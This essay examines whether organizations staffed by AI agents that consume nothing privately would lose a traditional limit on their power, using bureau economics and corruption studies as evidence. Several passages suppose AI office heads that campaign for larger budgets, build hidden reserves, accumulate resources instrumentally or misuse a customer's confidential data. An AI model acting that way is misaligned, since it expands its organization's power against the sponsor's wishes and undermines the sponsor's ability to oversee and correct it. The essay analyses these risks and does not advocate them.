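# AI subagents without private consumption: would organizations lose a limit on their power?

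## The argument and the terms it uses

Officials and managers usually keep some of what their organizations acquire for themselves, through high salaries, comfortable offices, short working days or plain theft. Economists have studied this for decades, in government bureaus and in firms, mostly as a loss to taxpayers and shareholders. It may also limit an organization's power, because money that an official spends on himself does not strengthen his ministry, army or company. AI agents, software systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, now do some of the work inside organizations. The diversion argument is that if these agents take nothing for themselves, this limit might disappear, and organizations made up of them might gain power faster than human ones do.

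Suppose a city council grants its roads office €100 million a year for an agreed list of repairs that could be done for as little as €80 million. The office uses up the other €20 million in ordinary ways. Its head spends €4 million on pay for himself and his deputies, well above what it would take to keep them. He spends €3 million on cars and panelled offices, €5 million on more staff than the work needs, so that nobody has to hurry, and €3 million on an overpriced contract with his brother's firm, which hands part of the money back to him. He loses the last €5 million because he is bad at buying asphalt.

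Suppose AI agents now run the office, while the council, the repairs and the €80 million stay the same. The new head draws no salary and has no brother, so €15 million is free. A faithful agent, which wants only what the council wants, would return the money. A zealot, which wants more of the bureau's output for its own sake, would spend it repairing roads that nobody had ordered. An AI head might also spend it on reserves, more computing capacity and a campaign for a budget of €120 million next year. Private spending is zero in all these cases, but only the campaigning head is building a larger office. Removing private wants therefore doesn't settle which objective remains. The office may also still lose the €5 million on asphalt, since a head with no wants at all can still be a poor buyer.

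Albania's government has already advertised an official of this kind. In September 2025 the prime minister presented parliament with Diella, a chatbot with the rank of minister, whose announced task is to help fight corruption in public spending. *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that its speech included the claim to have "no personal ambition or interests". By contrast, prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The investigation is still open, and the work on Diella was not among the suspect tenders. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), Diella has no staff or budget of its own, and its role in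 tenders is still under development.

### Consumption, slack and rent

Private consumption is the use of an organization's resources for a member's own benefit, such as excess pay, perks, leisure, or theft. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) listed what an official might want from his post: salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, and ease of managing and changing the bureau. Not everything on the list is private consumption. The bureau has to pay for a perquisite such as a chauffeur, but an official's good reputation may cost it nothing.

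Organizational slack is a broader term. It is the part of a budget above the lowest cost of the output delivered, which in the roads office is the whole €20 million. It therefore also includes passive waste, which is overspending that benefits nobody in the organization, such as the money lost on asphalt. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, a paper on how firms allocate investment money, defines slack in nearly the same way, as resources beyond the minimum that the assigned tasks require. Niskanen called it "fat".

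The organization theorists Richard Cyert and James March defined slack differently in 1963. In their definition, which Suzuki quotes, slack is whatever the organization has beyond "the payments required to maintain the coalition" of its managers. A company car is therefore not slack if the manager who drives it would resign without it.

The term "rent" rests on the same idea. It means whatever a member receives above the minimum that would keep him in the job and working. Suppose an engineer accepts a car in place of €10,000 of salary. The car gives him no rent, because if the office took it away, it would have to pay him the €10,000 instead. The head's kickback is all rent, because he would have stayed without it. Anyone who measures private benefit by counting cars will therefore include some that only replace salary.

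Wages also need to be distinguished from rents. Suppose a clerk earns €60,000 a year but would stay and work properly for €50,000. The €10,000 difference is his rent; the rest feeds and houses him and keeps him in the job. An AI agent's counterpart to that €50,000 is the cost of the chips and electricity it runs on. If an agent that does the clerk's job costs €8,000 a year to run, the office saves €52,000 by replacing him. Of that, €42,000 comes from cheaper labour, and the office would save it even if it had paid the clerk only €50,000. The diversion argument concerns only the other €10,000, the clerk's rent. In principle, an AI could also take a rent by using more computing than its task needs for some purpose of its own.

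The sponsor is whoever grants the budget, whether a legislature, an owner, or the user who pays for an AI agent's work. How much of the slack (the gap between budget and cost) a sponsor can recover depends partly on what the official wants. *The sponsor strikes back*, a dissertation on dealings between bureaus and their sponsors, uses two assumptions from the economic literature. The official is either a budget maximizer, who seeks the largest total budget, as in Niskanen's model, or a slack maximizer, who seeks the most slack.

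Organizational power covers both the resources an organization commands and its ability to get results against resistance. The two usually rise together, but a roads office with €30 million in the bank can still have nobody able to win a planning dispute. Organizational power is also different from the "power" on Niskanen's list, which an official enjoys personally and may lose when he retires.

### Two meanings of subagent

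In the theory of agents, a subagent is a goal-directed part of a larger agent. The larger agent is called a composite agent, and its choices result from its parts bargaining, voting or being aggregated in some other way. For example, a household robot might have one part that aims at clean floors and another that aims at quiet. If the robot vacuums at noon as a compromise, it looks from outside like a single agent that prefers to clean at midday.

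In deployed systems, a subagent is an AI instance that works on part of a joint task. A lead agent preparing a bridge contract might start three copies of the same model, one to compare prices, one to read the procurement rules and one to write the draft. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites AutoGPT, a rudimentary agent that can create further agents to help it. He compares this with the older usage in American agency law, where a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do part of the agent's work for a principal, and the agent is responsible to the principal for that person's conduct.

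What it means for a subagent to want nothing depends on which meaning of "subagent" is used. The instance that reads procurement rules may have no aim beyond reading them. The part of the robot that seeks quiet has an aim of its own by definition, and more influence over the robot's decisions would serve that aim. It might therefore compete for influence even if it consumes nothing in the ordinary sense.

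### The five premises

The diversion argument runs as follows.

1. Human organizations lose a share of their resources to private consumption.
2. That share would otherwise have added to their power.
3. AI subagents have no private consumption.
4. What AI subagents do not consume goes to collective goals.
5. Collective goals reward further accumulation.

So organizations made up of AI subagents lack a restraint that human organizations have, and their power will grow faster.

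Premises 1 and 2 are about people and don't rely on either meaning of "subagent". Premise 3 is about deployed instances. Premises 4 and 5 rely on the theoretical meaning, because "collective goals" presupposes some way for the aims of many parts to become the aim of a whole. Subagents might bargain their way to a common aim, or the parts might share one from the start, as in Carl Shulman's "superorganisms" of copied minds.

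A simple calculation shows what premise 5 contributes. Suppose an organization earns a yearly return *r* on its resources, its members consume a share *c* of that return, and it reinvests the rest. It then grows at the rate *r*(1 − *c*). If the return is 10 percent and members consume 30 percent of it, the organization grows 7 percent a year and doubles in a little over ten years. Without that consumption, it grows 10 percent a year and doubles in a little over seven. After thirty years, it is about 17 times its starting size, compared with between seven and eight times if members consume their share. The faster growth depends on the organization reinvesting what its members would have consumed. If it spent that 30 percent on road repairs every year, the city would have better roads, but the organization would still grow at 7 percent.

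The premises need different kinds of evidence. The premise that organizations lose resources to private consumption can be tested by measurement, through audits or comparisons of what the same output costs under different managers. A usable figure has to exclude passive waste and perks that stand in for salary. A large gap between budget and lowest cost does not establish the premise by itself, since all of it might be passive waste, such as bad asphalt deals.

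Premise 2 is harder to observe because it is about something that did not happen. The useful evidence is whether organizations grew stronger when reform, religious discipline or fear reduced private benefit and other conditions stayed much the same. They might not have, because the sponsor could have cut the budget by the amount saved, or members could have worked less hard once they had less to gain.

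The natural evidence for the claim that AI subagents have no private consumption is how they behave when they control money or computing and could divert some of it unobserved. Their design gives a reason to expect little diversion. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that most people dislike work, whereas developers can ostensibly design an AI agent's reward function, the measure its training optimizes, so that the agent does not shirk. They also warn that nobody can be sure what today's agents are optimizing. Kolt calls self-interest "arguably absent" in AI agents and describes the evidence for it as limited but growing. He cites, among other work, research on AI systems that seek power. But an agent that gathers resources because they help with almost any goal is engaged in instrumental accumulation, not private consumption, and such accumulation bears more on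 premise 5 than on premise 3.

One would have to follow the accounts to know whether unconsumed resources reach collective goals. The surplus might return to the sponsor, stay with the organization, or leave it. Kolt points out that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and that an agent with no interests of its own may still not be fully loyal to its user. For instance, it might use a customer's confidential information to train new models. The developer would then benefit even though nobody inside the customer's organization had consumed anything.

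Evidence on premise 5 would have to show what the collective goal is and whether it has a stopping point. "Repair the roads on this list" ends when the listed roads are repaired, but "Make this city's roads the best in Europe" has no stopping point in practice, and a larger budget helps with it every year. Researchers can use theory to work out which sorts of goal favour accumulation, but they have to observe real systems to find out which sorts of goal those systems have.

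### A recent statement of a close claim

The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument about companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which imagines a firm where AI systems hold every post, from the chief executive down. His running example is a Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. Such a firm, he writes, has no principal-agent problem, the conflict that arises when a person doing a job has different aims from the person they do it for. In his account, every employee optimizes only for the company's bottom line and has the judgment to see what matters most. The claim about employees' aims is premise 3 applied to a business, while the claim about their judgment concerns competence, and therefore passive waste.

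Patel expects firms of this kind to grow, coordinate and improve at unprecedented speed, and he thinks they will probably be much larger than today's. He argues mostly from copying, since a firm can duplicate its best engineer, or an entire team, and pool what all the copies learn. The missing conflict of aims is a small part of his case. As with the clerk above, he holds that an AI in a given role costs only the computing it uses. He suggests that $100 billion a year might be a sensible amount for Google to spend on computing for its central AI executive. That may look like an extravagant pay package, but on his account it is an input to the firm's decisions rather than a rent, because the money buys planning and simulation.

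Hadfield and Koh make a similar argument from the economics of the firm. Economists ask why one big firm does not produce everything, and the standard answers include agency problems and the difficulty of coordinating and passing on knowledge. Hadfield and Koh write that these obstacles seem intrinsic to people but not to AI. They expect profound consequences for the structure of whole industries if AI agents coordinate and resolve incentive problems better than people can.

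Patel writes at the head of his essay that he is "25% sure" it roughly describes how such firms will work. In a footnote, he also makes an exception, which he calls "the biggie", to the claim about conflicting aims. He expects the principal-agent problem between the AI systems that run the firm and the shareholders outside it to get worse, because the AI managers would suddenly know everything about the business while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. The shareholders, who are the firm's sponsor, could own a company in which no employee takes anything for itself and still be unable to tell whether the company needs the profits it keeps.

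## How officials turn budgets into private benefit

Shareholders who don't know what their company's work costs cannot tell whether the managers are keeping too much for themselves. Legislatures have the same problem with government bureaus, and economists have modeled it since the 1960s. In these models, an official knows what the work costs, the sponsor who funds it does not, and the two agree on a budget. How much of the budget becomes private benefit depends on what the official wants and how well the sponsor bargains.

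### Niskanen's model of 1968

Niskanen, who was then a defence analyst, gave the American Department of Defense as an example of a pure bureau. His model starts from what the sponsor is willing to pay. The value that the sponsor places on one more unit of output falls as output grows:

*V* = *a* − *bQ*

Here *Q* is the number of units, *a* is roughly the value of the first one, and *b* is how much the value drops with each further unit. The most the sponsor would pay for the whole programme is the sum of the values of all the units, *aQ* − (*b*/2)*Q*².

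A shopper who pays €2 a loaf stops buying when the next loaf is worth less than €2 to her. The earlier loaves were worth more to her than she paid, and economists call the difference consumer surplus. In Niskanen's model, a bureau instead offers a year's output for a year's budget, and the sponsor can only accept or go without. The sponsor will therefore accept any budget up to the full value of the programme, so the bureau can take the whole surplus.

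The bureau also has to deliver what it promised, so the budget must cover the lowest possible cost, which Niskanen writes as *cQ* + *dQ*². The *c* is the starting cost of a unit, and the *d* makes later units dearer. Within that limit, the head of the bureau seeks the largest budget he can get. If costs were no obstacle, he would expand until one more unit was worth nothing to the sponsor, at *Q* = *a*/*b*. If the money runs out earlier, he stops where the budget equals the cost. Setting *aQ* − (*b*/2)*Q*² equal to *cQ* + *dQ*² and dividing by *Q* gives

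*Q* = 2(*a* − *c*)/(*b* + 2*d*).

Niskanen worked through an example with *a* = 200, *b* = 1, *c* = 75 and *d* = 0.25. A competitive industry would produce 100 units, a private monopoly 50, and the bureau 166.7 units on a budget of 19,444. The bureau's last unit costs about 158 but is worth about 33 to the sponsor. The bureau can cover the difference because the sponsor paid far more for the early units than they cost.

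This bureau produces too much, but Niskanen writes that it has no "fat", his word for slack, because it spends its whole budget on output at the lowest possible cost. In his model, slack appears only if additional output stops being worth anything to the sponsor before the budget runs out. With the cost figures above, the first unit would have to be worth more than 300 to the sponsor, instead of 200, for that to happen.

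Yet the head of this bureau has private motives. Niskanen contended that salary, perquisites, reputation, power and the other rewards he listed all rise with the total budget. He therefore used the budget as a proxy for all of them, even for officials who care little about money and a great deal about reform. Some of these rewards, such as the importance a general gains from running a bigger programme, don't come out of the programme's funds.

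If most officials were like this, organizations would lose little to private consumption, which would undermine premise 1 of the diversion argument. Replacing an ambitious human head with an AI zealot would change nothing, because the human would already be spending the whole budget on output.

A bureau's suppliers also gain from its spending. Niskanen's table includes what he calls factor surplus, the amount that suppliers of labour, land and materials receive above the least they would have accepted. It is 3,472 for the bureau and 1,250 for the competitive industry, because the bureau buys so much that it drives prices up. Some of those suppliers may be the bureau's own staff. If the bureau has to pay €60,000 to attract its last engineer and pays all the others the same, those who would have come for €50,000 each receive a rent of €10,000, although the bureau could not have hired its full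 staff for less. A bureau with no slack can therefore still pay rents to its engineers, and replacing them with AI would eliminate those rents.

### The discretionary budget

In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist Friedman compares two hypothetical officials to argue against Niskanen's assumption that officials maximize their budgets. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and the rent. Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Friedman asks which of them the reader would rather be, and concludes that officials should care about the surplus left after required spending, not the size of the budget.

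The choice is easy partly because hardly anybody cares about paper for tax forms. If Abe were buying vaccines for children, some people would choose his job. But Friedman is right that an official with a large budget has little to consume if the work uses all of it.

Niskanen had seen waste all over government, but waste was a special case in his model. Weimer, a former student, recalls in his obituary of Niskanen, *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), that this troubled Niskanen in the evening seminars he taught. In 1974, Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger proposed a correction in which officials want the discretionary budget, also called slack.

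Niskanen revised his model along these lines in 1975, so that the official cares about his income and perquisites, which depend on both the bureau's output and its discretionary budget. As Weimer explains, a manager in a private firm can usually take part of the surplus as pay, because there it is profit. Civil service rules do not allow the official to do this, so he takes the surplus in other forms, such as an easier job in which he need not make sure that his staff and equipment are fully busy. He also has a reason to hide the surplus, because a sponsor who learned the true cost might grant less next year.

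Private benefit in a bureau is therefore likely to look like an ordinary expense, since an idle engineer appears in the accounts like any other engineer. Oliver Williamson described something similar in 1964 and called it "expense preference", meaning that managers value certain expenses for more than what they add to output. Wyckoff (1990), in *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, cites him for the claim that officials hire excess staff to increase their own power and prestige. Wyckoff takes the term "slack" from Cyert and March, but he applies it to all spending above the minimum cost of production, including payments needed to keep managers from leaving, which Cyert and March exclude.

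### One office under four heads

An example shows how much depends on the official's objective. Suppose a town council pays a roads office to resurface streets. The first kilometre is worth about €100,000 to the council, each further kilometre is worth €1,000 less than the one before, and every kilometre costs €60,000. In thousands of euros, the marginal value is 100 − *Q*, and the most the council would pay for *Q* kilometres is 100*Q* − *Q*²/2. The office makes an all-or-nothing offer, as in Niskanen's model.

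The gap between budget and cost is 100*Q* − *Q*²/2 − 60*Q*, or 40*Q* − *Q*²/2, which is largest at 40 kilometres. A slack maximizer therefore asks for 3,200, spends 2,400 on the roads and has 800 left to enjoy.

A budget maximizer keeps going until the cost equals the budget. That happens at 80 kilometres, where both are 4,800 and he has nothing left over.

A faithful agent also stops at 40 kilometres, because the next kilometre would cost more than the council thinks it is worth. But he asks only for the 2,400 the work costs.

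Most real officials probably want some of both. Suppose one of them values spending on roads a third as much as slack. He maximizes 40*Q* − *Q*²/2 plus a third of 60*Q*, which comes to 60*Q* − *Q*²/2 and is highest at 60 kilometres. His budget is then 4,200, of which 3,600 goes into roads and 600 is slack.

| Head of the office | Kilometres | Budget | Cost | Slack | Net gain to the council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
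| Slack maximizer | 40 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 800 | 0 |
| Mixed official | 60 | 4,200 | 3,600 | 600 | 0 |
| Budget maximizer | 80 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Faithful agent | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 800 |

Suppose the council replaces the slack maximizer with an AI that consumes nothing. If the AI is a budget maximizer, output doubles and the budget grows by half. If it is a faithful agent, output stays the same and the budget falls by a quarter. The budget maximizer therefore has twice the budget of the faithful agent, even though neither takes anything for itself.

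The budget maximizer's extra roads cost 2,400. Only 800 of that is money the slack maximizer kept as slack, and the council pays the other 1,600 through a larger budget. Adding the old slack to the organization's spending would therefore understate how much its spending grows in this case. This result depends on the office's ability to make an all-or-nothing offer.

The effect of removing an official's desire for private benefit also depends on what else he wanted. The mixed official still prefers more road spending, and even a faint preference now decides his choice, so he expands to 80 kilometres. The slack maximizer wanted nothing else, so he now has no reason to prefer 40 kilometres to 80 or to none, and whoever builds his AI successor has to supply an objective from scratch. The change would make no difference to an official who valued road spending at least two thirds as much as slack,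 because he would already expand to 80 kilometres and consume nothing.

In *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats*, Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée (2013) study an official who values output plus some fraction of the unspent budget. They observe that an official who cares more about the mission is not necessarily better aligned with the sponsor that funds her, because she cares less about what production costs. The sponsor in their model cannot observe output and can only fix the budget. It still prefers the more motivated official and gives her more money, but it also limits her budget because she tends to produce too much.

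Wyckoff drew the choice between budget and slack as a single curve. Slack first grows with the budget, peaks at the budget a slack maximizer would choose, and then falls to zero at the budget a budget maximizer would choose. In the roads office, a budget of 1,800 leaves 600 of slack, 3,200 leaves 800, 4,200 leaves 600 and 4,800 leaves none. The official gives up 200 of slack when the budget goes from 3,200 to 4,200, and another 600 when it goes from 4,200 to 4,800.

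Wyckoff argued that this trade-off changes as a country gets richer. Slack is a small part of most budgets, so a sponsor whose income is growing will tolerate a given percentage increase in slack more easily than the same increase in the whole budget. For example, he wrote that a 10% raise for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, is much easier to get than a 10% increase in the Pentagon's budget. He predicted that modern federal bureaus would end up close to the slack maximizer's point on the curve.

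His proof needs strong assumptions. Officials must keep roughly the same balance of tastes as their options grow, and as the sponsor's income rises, its position without the bureau must not improve. He therefore excluded local services, because residents can move to another town and take their income with them. If he is right about the federal bureaus, an AI budget maximizer would make the biggest difference there. An official with no taste for slack would go to the far end of the curve, however much slack that meant giving up.

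### When the sponsor wants no more

Suppose AI agents take over so much of the work that a kilometre costs 30 instead of 60. A budget maximizer could now pay for 140 kilometres, but the council does not value any kilometre after the hundredth, so a longer programme would not increase his budget. He stops at 100 kilometres with a budget of 5,000. The work costs 3,000, which leaves 2,000.

An official with private wants would spend the 2,000 on them. An AI budget maximizer has no use for the money, and its objective of getting the largest budget doesn't directly determine where the money should go. If the designers haven't decided that, the system will do so in some way they did not plan.

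The zealot and the budget maximizer made the same choice at a cost of 60, but here they differ. The zealot wants roads, so he would use the surplus of 2,000 to resurface about 67 more kilometres that the council doesn't want. A faithful agent would have asked for 2,100 and resurfaced 70 kilometres, so he would have had no surplus.

The budget maximizer might waste the money. Niskanen expected a bureau in this position to care about its costs only enough to make sure they used up the budget it could obtain, because a visible surplus can lead to a budget cut. In the roads office, falling costs help a budget maximizer until they reach 50 a kilometre, when he can pay for all 100 kilometres. Further savings bring neither a larger budget nor more of the output that the council values. An AI head with this objective would have no reason to economize on its own computing, for example, so it would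 produce passive waste even though it consumed nothing for pleasure.

The office could also spend the surplus on persuading the council to want more roads. Niskanen thought officials would put much of their time into promotion, and he found that it is especially effective when the sponsor's demand is the limit. Suppose a campaign raises the value of the first kilometre from 100 to 120 and nothing else changes. The office's best offer is now 120 kilometres for 7,200. The roads cost 3,600, which leaves 3,600 for the next campaign. This is instrumental accumulation without any private consumption by officials.

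Human officials already hold on to money that they don't consume. American agencies must generally return unspent funds when the fiscal year ends on 30 September. Khalil and colleagues report that the Defense Department's inspector general examined 75 purchases scheduled for the end of fiscal year 2004 and found 74 of them hastily planned or improperly funded. The department had also put $2 billion of unspent money into an account meant for information technology, apparently to spend later out of Congress's sight. Some of this money may have paid for private comforts, but the $2 billion looks more like a reserve for the organization.

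### Officials who prefer a small office

In the models so far, officials want either money to spend or money to enjoy. Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, argued that senior officials often want neither. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he argued that a large budget mostly benefits junior staff and outside contractors, while senior officials have to fight for it. In what he called "bureau-shaping", senior officials instead seek a small office close to ministers, with clever colleagues and interesting policy questions, and gladly hand routine work to others. He had also pointed out in 1986 that if a change of political will at the top was enough to stop the state from growing, budget maximization could hardly be a necessary feature of bureaus.

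A bureau-shaping head of the roads office would keep a dozen planners and hire a contractor to lay the asphalt. He may take no slack. His private benefit is the kind of work he does, and it leaves the organization with fewer people and machines under its own control, even if the roads cost the same.

The diversion argument therefore need not depend on money. If an AI head finds managing asphalt crews no duller than drafting policy, it has one less reason to contract the work out, and its office might grow because it doesn't mind running a large one. Growth would still depend on the AI's objective, since a faithful agent would hire a contractor whenever that was cheaper.

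### Sponsors who set the terms

All these calculations assume that the official makes one offer and the sponsor takes it or gets nothing, which gives the official a great advantage. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) argues that this misrepresents how legislatures work. A legislature makes the final decision on the budget, and it can decide how the bargaining proceeds.

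They replaced the all-or-nothing offer with a price per unit. A legislative committee announces that it will pay the bureau a flat sum for each unit, and the two sides agree on the sum. In one version, demand-revealing oversight, the committee first discloses how many units it would buy at each price. In the other, demand-concealing oversight, the committee doesn't disclose this, and the bureau must first state how many units it would supply at each price.

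With costs back at 60, a budget maximizer in the roads office now behaves very differently. Suppose the council reveals its demand, which is 100 minus the price. A price of 50 would bring the largest budget but would not cover the office's costs, so the office quotes 60. The council orders 40 kilometres and pays 2,400. If the council conceals its demand, the office still quotes its true cost of 60, because that brings the largest order it can cover. In both cases the result is the same as with the faithful agent, and the council gains 800.

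Miller and Moe note that a slack maximizer would act like a private contractor. If the council reveals its demand, he quotes 80 per kilometre and sells 20 kilometres for 1,600, of which 400 is slack. Replacing him with an AI budget maximizer would still double output to 40 kilometres, but the council's net gain would rise from 200 to 800. If the council conceals its demand, the slack maximizer must take the price as given and supplies 40 kilometres at cost, so the outcome is the same whatever the official wants.

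The same terms deal with the surplus that arose when costs fell to 30 per kilometre. If the council conceals its demand, it gets 70 kilometres for 2,100, which leaves no surplus. If it reveals its demand, the office charges 50 per kilometre, and the council orders 50 kilometres for 2,500, leaving the office with 1,000 after costs. In *An Incentive-Compatibility Approach to the Problem of Monitoring a Bureau*, Claar (1998) likewise has the bureau announce a cost per unit instead of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

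This is a serious objection to the claim that an official without private wants must produce a larger organization, but it depends on the sponsor's skill. Miller and Moe concede that Niskanen's advantage largely returns if the committee reveals its demand and stops requiring a price per unit, because the bureau can then report costs that match whatever the committee would pay. It also returns if the committee's members value the programme far more than the legislature as a whole does. Concealment also becomes less effective over time, because the bureau learns something about what the sponsor wants from every budget decision.

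They also assume that a committee can easily see what its suppliers are after, because a bureaucrat wants budget and a contractor wants profit. A sponsor of AI systems may not have this advantage. If Hadfield and Koh's warning about AI agents' objectives is right, a council might not know whether its roads office is a faithful agent or a budget maximizer. It would then have to bargain as if the office were a budget maximizer, which is the more expensive case.

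The size of the budget also depends on what happens if the talks fail. In the 1968 model, the sponsor then gets nothing. Niskanen (1996), in *A Reassessment*, called this a mistake that he, as a former budget official, should have avoided. Real negotiations usually start from a base, often last year's budget. Suppose that without a new agreement the roads office carries on with 20 kilometres for 1,200, which leaves the council a net gain of 600. The council will reject any offer that gives it less, so the budget maximizer can get at most 3,600 for 60 kilometres, instead of 4,800 for 80. If the base is 40 kilometres for 2,400, he cannot expand the budget at all.

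Niskanen later dropped budget maximization and assumed instead that officials maximize the discretionary budget. He suspected that his years in defence had misled him, since officers can win promotion only within their own service and so have more reason than other officials to want it to grow. Studies had also found that officials' salaries were only weakly tied to their bureaus' budgets. He now concluded that budgets are too large, that output may be too small, and that bureaus are normally wasteful. He kept the zealot, who expands output and resists waste, as a special case, but thought that zealots usually lose to officials who benefit from the slack.

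Those people include the politicians who oversee the bureau. In the revised account, they threaten it with closer scrutiny unless it spends part of the slack in ways that suit them, such as placing jobs and contracts in their districts. The bureau agrees so that it can spend the rest as it likes, and both sides have little reason to reduce the total slack.

Suppose the head of the roads office has 800 in slack. He keeps 400 for himself, and the roads committee makes him spend the other 400 on overpriced contractors in its members' wards. An AI head with no private wants would free the 400 he kept. But the committee members would still control the budget and want contracts for their wards, so they might then ask for all 800.

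## How much of their resources organizations lose to private benefit

A slack maximizer in the roads office keeps a quarter of his budget and a budget maximizer keeps nothing, but both results come from invented costs. Only measurements can show whether real officials are more like the slack maximizer or the budget maximizer.

The economist Thomas McGuire published the first direct empirical tests of Niskanen's ideas in 1981. The roads office illustrates one of the predictions he tested. When a kilometre costs €60,000, the budget maximizer resurfaces 80 kilometres for €4.8 million. If the cost falls by 10 percent, to €54,000, he can afford 92 kilometres, and the council will pay €4.968 million for them. Output rises by 15 percent, so total spending rises even though each kilometre costs less, a pattern economists call elastic demand. A budget maximizer always produces this pattern as long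 as costs limit him, because he uses every saving to resurface more road and the council pays more for the longer programme.

McGuire also derived predictions about how strongly a bureau's demand for labour should respond to its price. Existing research on government activity supported neither set of predictions.

This is evidence against the model in which an official spends everything on output, but it doesn't show how much real officials keep. Demand can fail to be elastic whether an official maximizes slack, serves the sponsor faithfully, or maximizes a budget and already gets all the money the sponsor will ever grant. Niskanen himself had abandoned the budget-maximizing model by 1996. To find out how much officials keep, researchers have had to look for the money directly.

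### Missing money

In the early 1990s, Uganda's government paid primary schools a grant for each pupil to cover books, chalk and other costs besides wages. The money went through district offices. Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *Local Capture*, compared what the central government had paid out between 1991 and 1995 with what 250 schools had received. On average, the schools got 13 percent of the money. In the yearly data, 73 percent of schools got less than 5 percent of what they were due. By 1995, the share had risen only to 22 percent.

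The schools' records are fairly trustworthy. Schools kept them for their own use and did not send them to any authority, so they had little reason to understate what they received. Cheque records confirmed that the central government had released the grants, and the districts' books confirmed that the districts had received them, so the losses happened between the district offices and the schools. Reinikka and Svensson checked whether the districts had moved the money to other public services and found no evidence of higher spending there.

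The grant was easy to capture because it came as money, whereas clinics received ready-made kits of drugs, and because most parents and teachers did not know their school was entitled to it. Teachers knew their own salaries and would have complained if they had not been paid. But officials could still pay salaries to teachers who did not exist, and a payroll clean-up revealed that 20 percent of salaries in 1993 had gone to such "ghosts".

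The share of the missing grant money that went to private consumption is less clear. Newspapers reported indictments of district education officers after the survey came out, which suggests some theft. But Reinikka and Svensson heard that on the day the money arrived, district officials met local politicians and well-connected citizens to decide how to use it. Some of it went to higher allowances for councillors and local officers, which is private consumption. The anecdotes suggest most of it went to patronage and political activities. An official who wanted nothing for himself but wanted his party to stay in office might have spent the money on the same supporters. Replacing him with an AI that had the same political goal but no private wants would not have helped the schools.

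Reinikka and Svensson later found that a newspaper campaign informing schools about the grant substantially reduced the amount officials captured. Kuecken and Valfort re-examined that result in *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*. If the original finding is right, much of the loss depended on what the schools knew, and the government could reduce it without finding officials who wanted less for themselves.

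Nobody can tell what a village road cost by looking at it. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) therefore had engineers independently estimate what more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia should have cost, based on the price and quantity of all the materials and labour in each road. He compared their estimates with what the villages said they had spent. He also randomly varied how closely the government monitored the projects.

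In Indonesian villages with a 4 percent chance of a government audit, 27.7 percent of reported spending was missing, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. In villages that knew an audit was certain, 19.2 percent was missing.

The difference of 8.5 percentage points is the experiment's clearest evidence of deliberate diversion, because the threat of an audit does not give builders new skills, although it may make them more careful. *Controlling Corruption* also reports that audits led villages to put more materials into the roads but did not change the prices they reported, as one would expect if some villages had been billing for gravel they never laid.

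The remaining 19.2 percent is harder to interpret. Some of it may be theft by people who expected to get away with it because the auditors came from an agency often considered corrupt. But honest overpayment, poor bookkeeping and mistakes in the engineers' estimates could also produce a gap.

Olken also tested increasing villagers' participation in the monitoring, which reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, according to the working version of *Monitoring Corruption*. A labourer notices when he hasn't been paid, whereas missing gravel is a small loss to each villager. Teachers' wages and the school grant in Uganda differed in a similar way.

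Research on foreign aid that looks for money in private hands finds smaller amounts. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2021) compares the timing of aid payments to highly aid-dependent countries with changes in bank deposits abroad. Deposits rose sharply when aid arrived, but only in financial centres known for bank secrecy and private wealth management. If aid had just given local businesses more money to keep abroad, deposits would probably have risen in other financial centres too. The paper also checks that wars, natural disasters and financial crises do not explain the pattern.

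The estimates imply that about 7.5 percent of the aid leaked into these accounts at the sample average, and more in countries where aid was larger relative to the economy. This is probably a better measure of private consumption than the Ugandan figure, since officials are unlikely to pay for a ministry's work from a secret account in a tax haven. But it leaves out money officials spent at home or kept in cash.

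### Time and perks

Members of an organization can also benefit privately by skipping work. *Missing in Action* (Chaudhury, Hammer, Kremer and colleagues, 2006) reports the results of unannounced visits to primary schools and clinics in Bangladesh, Ecuador, India, Indonesia, Peru and Uganda. On average, 19 percent of teachers and 35 percent of health workers were absent.

Absence is an imperfect measure of leisure. An absent nurse may be ill or at a meeting in the capital, and a teacher who is present may not be teaching. In India, a quarter of government primary school teachers were absent, but only about half were teaching when the visitors arrived. Counting absences would therefore miss much of the lost work. Studies that track money miss it too, because an absent teacher's salary still reaches its intended recipient.

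Perks in large companies are easier to see, because companies disclose some of them. Yermack (2006), in *Flights of Fancy*, studied chief executives who used company aircraft for private trips. The shares of companies that had disclosed this perk returned over 4 percent a year less than market benchmarks. That shortfall is much more than the flights could have cost, so it can't measure what the executives consumed. Perhaps boards that are generous with aircraft are also lax about bad investments. If so, replacing the chief executive with an AI would save the cost of the private flights but would not by itself fix the investments.

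### Active and passive waste in Italian purchasing

The most useful measurement for the diversion argument comes from a study of what Italian public bodies paid for paper, printers, desks and other ordinary goods between 1999 and 2005. In *Active and passive waste in government spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) tried to measure how much of the overspending benefited the officials who did the buying. They call that part active waste and the rest passive waste.

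Prat, Bandiera and Valletti used a survey by Italy's statistical agency, which covered 6,068 purchases of 21 kinds of goods by 208 public bodies. Some bodies consistently paid more than others for equivalent goods. The working-paper version, *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2008), reported that the central administration paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous bodies, with local government in between.

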